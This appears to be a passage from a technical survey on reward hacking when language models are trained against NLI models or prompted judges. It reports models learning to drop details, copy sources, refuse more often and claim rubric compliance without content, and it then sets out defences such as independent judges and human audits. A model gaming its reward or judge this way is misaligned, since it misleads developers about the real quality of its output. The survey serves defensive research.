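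But the raters, whom Roit and colleagues had told to reject even slight deviations, still found far more errors than the NLI model did. A majority of raters judged 39 of the 100 summaries from the best system to be unsupported. In 28 of these, the fault was a local addition, such as a name, number, place or job title. The NLI model had accepted most of them. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador, although the article named him without giving his job. Roit and colleagues point out that training cannot correct errors that the reward does not detect.

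Training also led the summariser to give less information. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose NLI result had changed during training, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them the summariser had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had used a more general description. The effect was strongest in the smallest summariser, with 220 million parameters, whose summaries were half as long as the reference summaries.

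This reward tested only the forward direction, which permits omissions. Also testing the backward direction would remove the benefit of dropping details if the NLI model detected the loss, but summaries have to leave some details out.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained summarisers against five NLI models, separately and together. In every case, the summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The models all rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores did little to prevent them.

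### When copying is the cheapest way to score

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a similar reward for answers based on retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model considered supported by the passages. If *ρ* is the share of sentences copied from the passages, *s*_c the support rate for copied sentences and *s*_a the rate for the others, then

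reward = *s*_a + *ρ*(*s*_c − *s*_a).

Copied sentences are nearly always supported, so copying more raises the reward without making the model's own sentences more accurate. For example, if 97% of copied sentences and 85% of the model's own sentences are supported, increasing the copied share from 40% to 80% raises the reward from about 0.90 to 0.95.

The table shows the results of training Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question. The last column gives the exact-match score against the expected short answers.

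| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Each penalty reduced copying but led to more refusals and emptier answers. Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence earned credit only if it was supported, was not copied and added information beyond the question. They also compared individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a good sentence could not earn credit for a copied one beside it. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, as measured by a judge not used in training, and human annotators confirmed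 the fall. The models also wrote more supported sentences of their own, and two other judges rated the whole answers about as highly as those before training.

A two-way test would be better at catching some of these shortcuts, because a refusal or a very short text does not entail a detailed source, but copying would still pass. A style score might discourage copying, but a rewriter could copy most of the source and change only the words that affect the style score most. Giving credit sentence by sentence might also help against this partial copying, though Pham and colleagues did not test it on rewriting.

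### Rewriters trained with other rewards

Several recent studies train rewriters by reinforcement learning, but they measure content in other ways. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) combines style scores with a consistency reward,

consistency = (1/*m*) Σⱼ maxᵢ similarity(*y*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ),

where *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the words or word parts of the rewrite and *x*ᵢ those of the source. Each word in the rewrite needs a close match in the source, but words in the source do not need a match in the rewrite. The formula therefore checks mainly for additions and has no direct penalty for omissions.

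Copying is a recurring concern in this work. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) designs its similarity reward to preserve meaning without encouraging near-copies. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) scores simplifications by comparing their words with the source and a reference version. It subtracts a penalty for copying and another based on length, because extra text could match more words in the reference. *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) trains a rewriter to make texts easier to translate and uses a KL penalty to discourage nonsense that scores well.

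None of these four rewards is a two-way entailment test. They show which problems developers expect or have to correct, but not how often a rewriter would exploit such a test.

### Prompted judges as targets

Models have also learned to exploit prompted judges during training. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model was trained to answer science questions while Qwen3-32B scored its answers against lists of requirements. Under one training method, the model increasingly claimed that its answers met the requirements without supplying the content. A keyword search flagged 75.2% of these answers, compared with 1.7% under another method. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to ignore such claims, the first method's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's hardly changed.

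A stronger judge can reduce the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak and a strong judge on medical questions, using a separate panel of judges as the reference. Under the weak judge, the rate of wrongly given credit began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The model trained with the weak judge peaked on an outside medical benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

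Some exploits are much cruder. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small model checked mathematics answers, and its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's assessment after about 450 training iterations. Most of the exploits were a single character or a long stretch of meaningless text.

The direction of a judge's errors matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared the training reward with the true score on a task where every answer could be scored exactly. Training on the exact score raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Training on a measure that counted only recall produced a reward of 0.974, but the true score fell to 0.692 as the model cited more and more items. Testing only the backward direction has a similar weakness, because it ignores additions.

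If a test is so strict that it rejects every candidate, they all earn the same reward, and the training program has no basis for ranking them.

### What has been demonstrated for rewriting

Experiments have shown that models trained on one-way support rewards learn to omit details and copy the source, and that prompted judges can reward empty claims. The risk that a rewriter would learn to exploit a two-way test is partly conjecture. HANS shows that some NLI models accept sentences with subject and object swapped, but it does not show that a rewriter would learn to swap them. Similarly, evidence that a model accepts vague words or irrelevant additions does not show that a rewriter would learn to use them.

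The closest evidence comes from the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task, in which human workers' pay depended on an NLI model's output. The model accepted some sentences that had changed the meaning. A trained rewriter can make far more attempts than those workers could, so it is reasonable to expect it to exploit such errors, though how often it would do so is unknown. The rate will probably depend on the NLI model, the style score and the length of training.

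### Defences

A second judge helps most when its errors differ from the first judge's. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 2% of unfaithful candidates. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.04%, and the chance that at least one of 50 unfaithful candidates passes falls from 64% with one judge to 2% with two. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the chance falls only to about 40%.

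Models with similar training tend to share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more when their initial training on general text was done separately, even if they later learned from the same labelled examples. In experiments on general summary quality and helpfulness, an evaluator trained on the same examples as the reward models missed some reward hacking that an independent one revealed. It is therefore better to choose a second judge from another model family, with different training data.

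If a second judge helps select rewrites, the rewriter is being optimized against that judge too. To measure exploitation, a developer needs another judge that is not used in training or selection. Even an accurate judge will miss some shortcuts. For example, a judge that checks for support should accept copied sentences, because the source does support them. The developer should therefore also track how much text the rewriter copies, how long its rewrites are, and how often each direction of entailment fails.

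Retraining the NLI model on the errors found can remove a known weakness. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, about 8% of its original size, and most of their models then did very well on HANS. The improvement did not always carry over to sentence types left out of the added examples. In one case, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that did entail their hypotheses, possibly because it had learned to reject every passive premise. That would be a serious fault in a test for rewrites, since changing passive to active is an ordinary change of style. A developer should therefore measure false rejections after retraining, then run the rewriter against the new model to look for new exploits.

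Limiting optimisation also reduces the risk. If the test wrongly accepts 2% of unfaithful candidates, trying ten of them instead of 50 lowers the chance of accepting at least one from 64% to 18%. In training, a developer can limit optimisation by using a KL penalty or stopping early. But these limits can prevent real improvement. Roit and colleagues' summaries received better human ratings under the weaker limit, though that system also sampled its words more freely, which may explain part of the difference. It is sensible to stop training when the held-out judge's score stops rising, even if the training reward is still increasing.

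People should check a sample of the rewrites the system selects, because selection can make these less reliable than ordinary candidates. If 2% of them are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no errors. Finding no errors in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. A developer can also check rewrites with unusually high style scores, but should report the error rate for that group separately from the random sample's.

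It helps to have several people check each rewrite and mark any phrase they think is wrong. Roit and colleagues' raters agreed unanimously on whether the source supported the summary for only 60% of summaries, but the phrases they marked showed that the NLI model had accepted added names, numbers and job titles. The developer should repeat the audit whenever the rewriter or the judge changes, because an error rate measured on one rewriter's output may not hold for the next.
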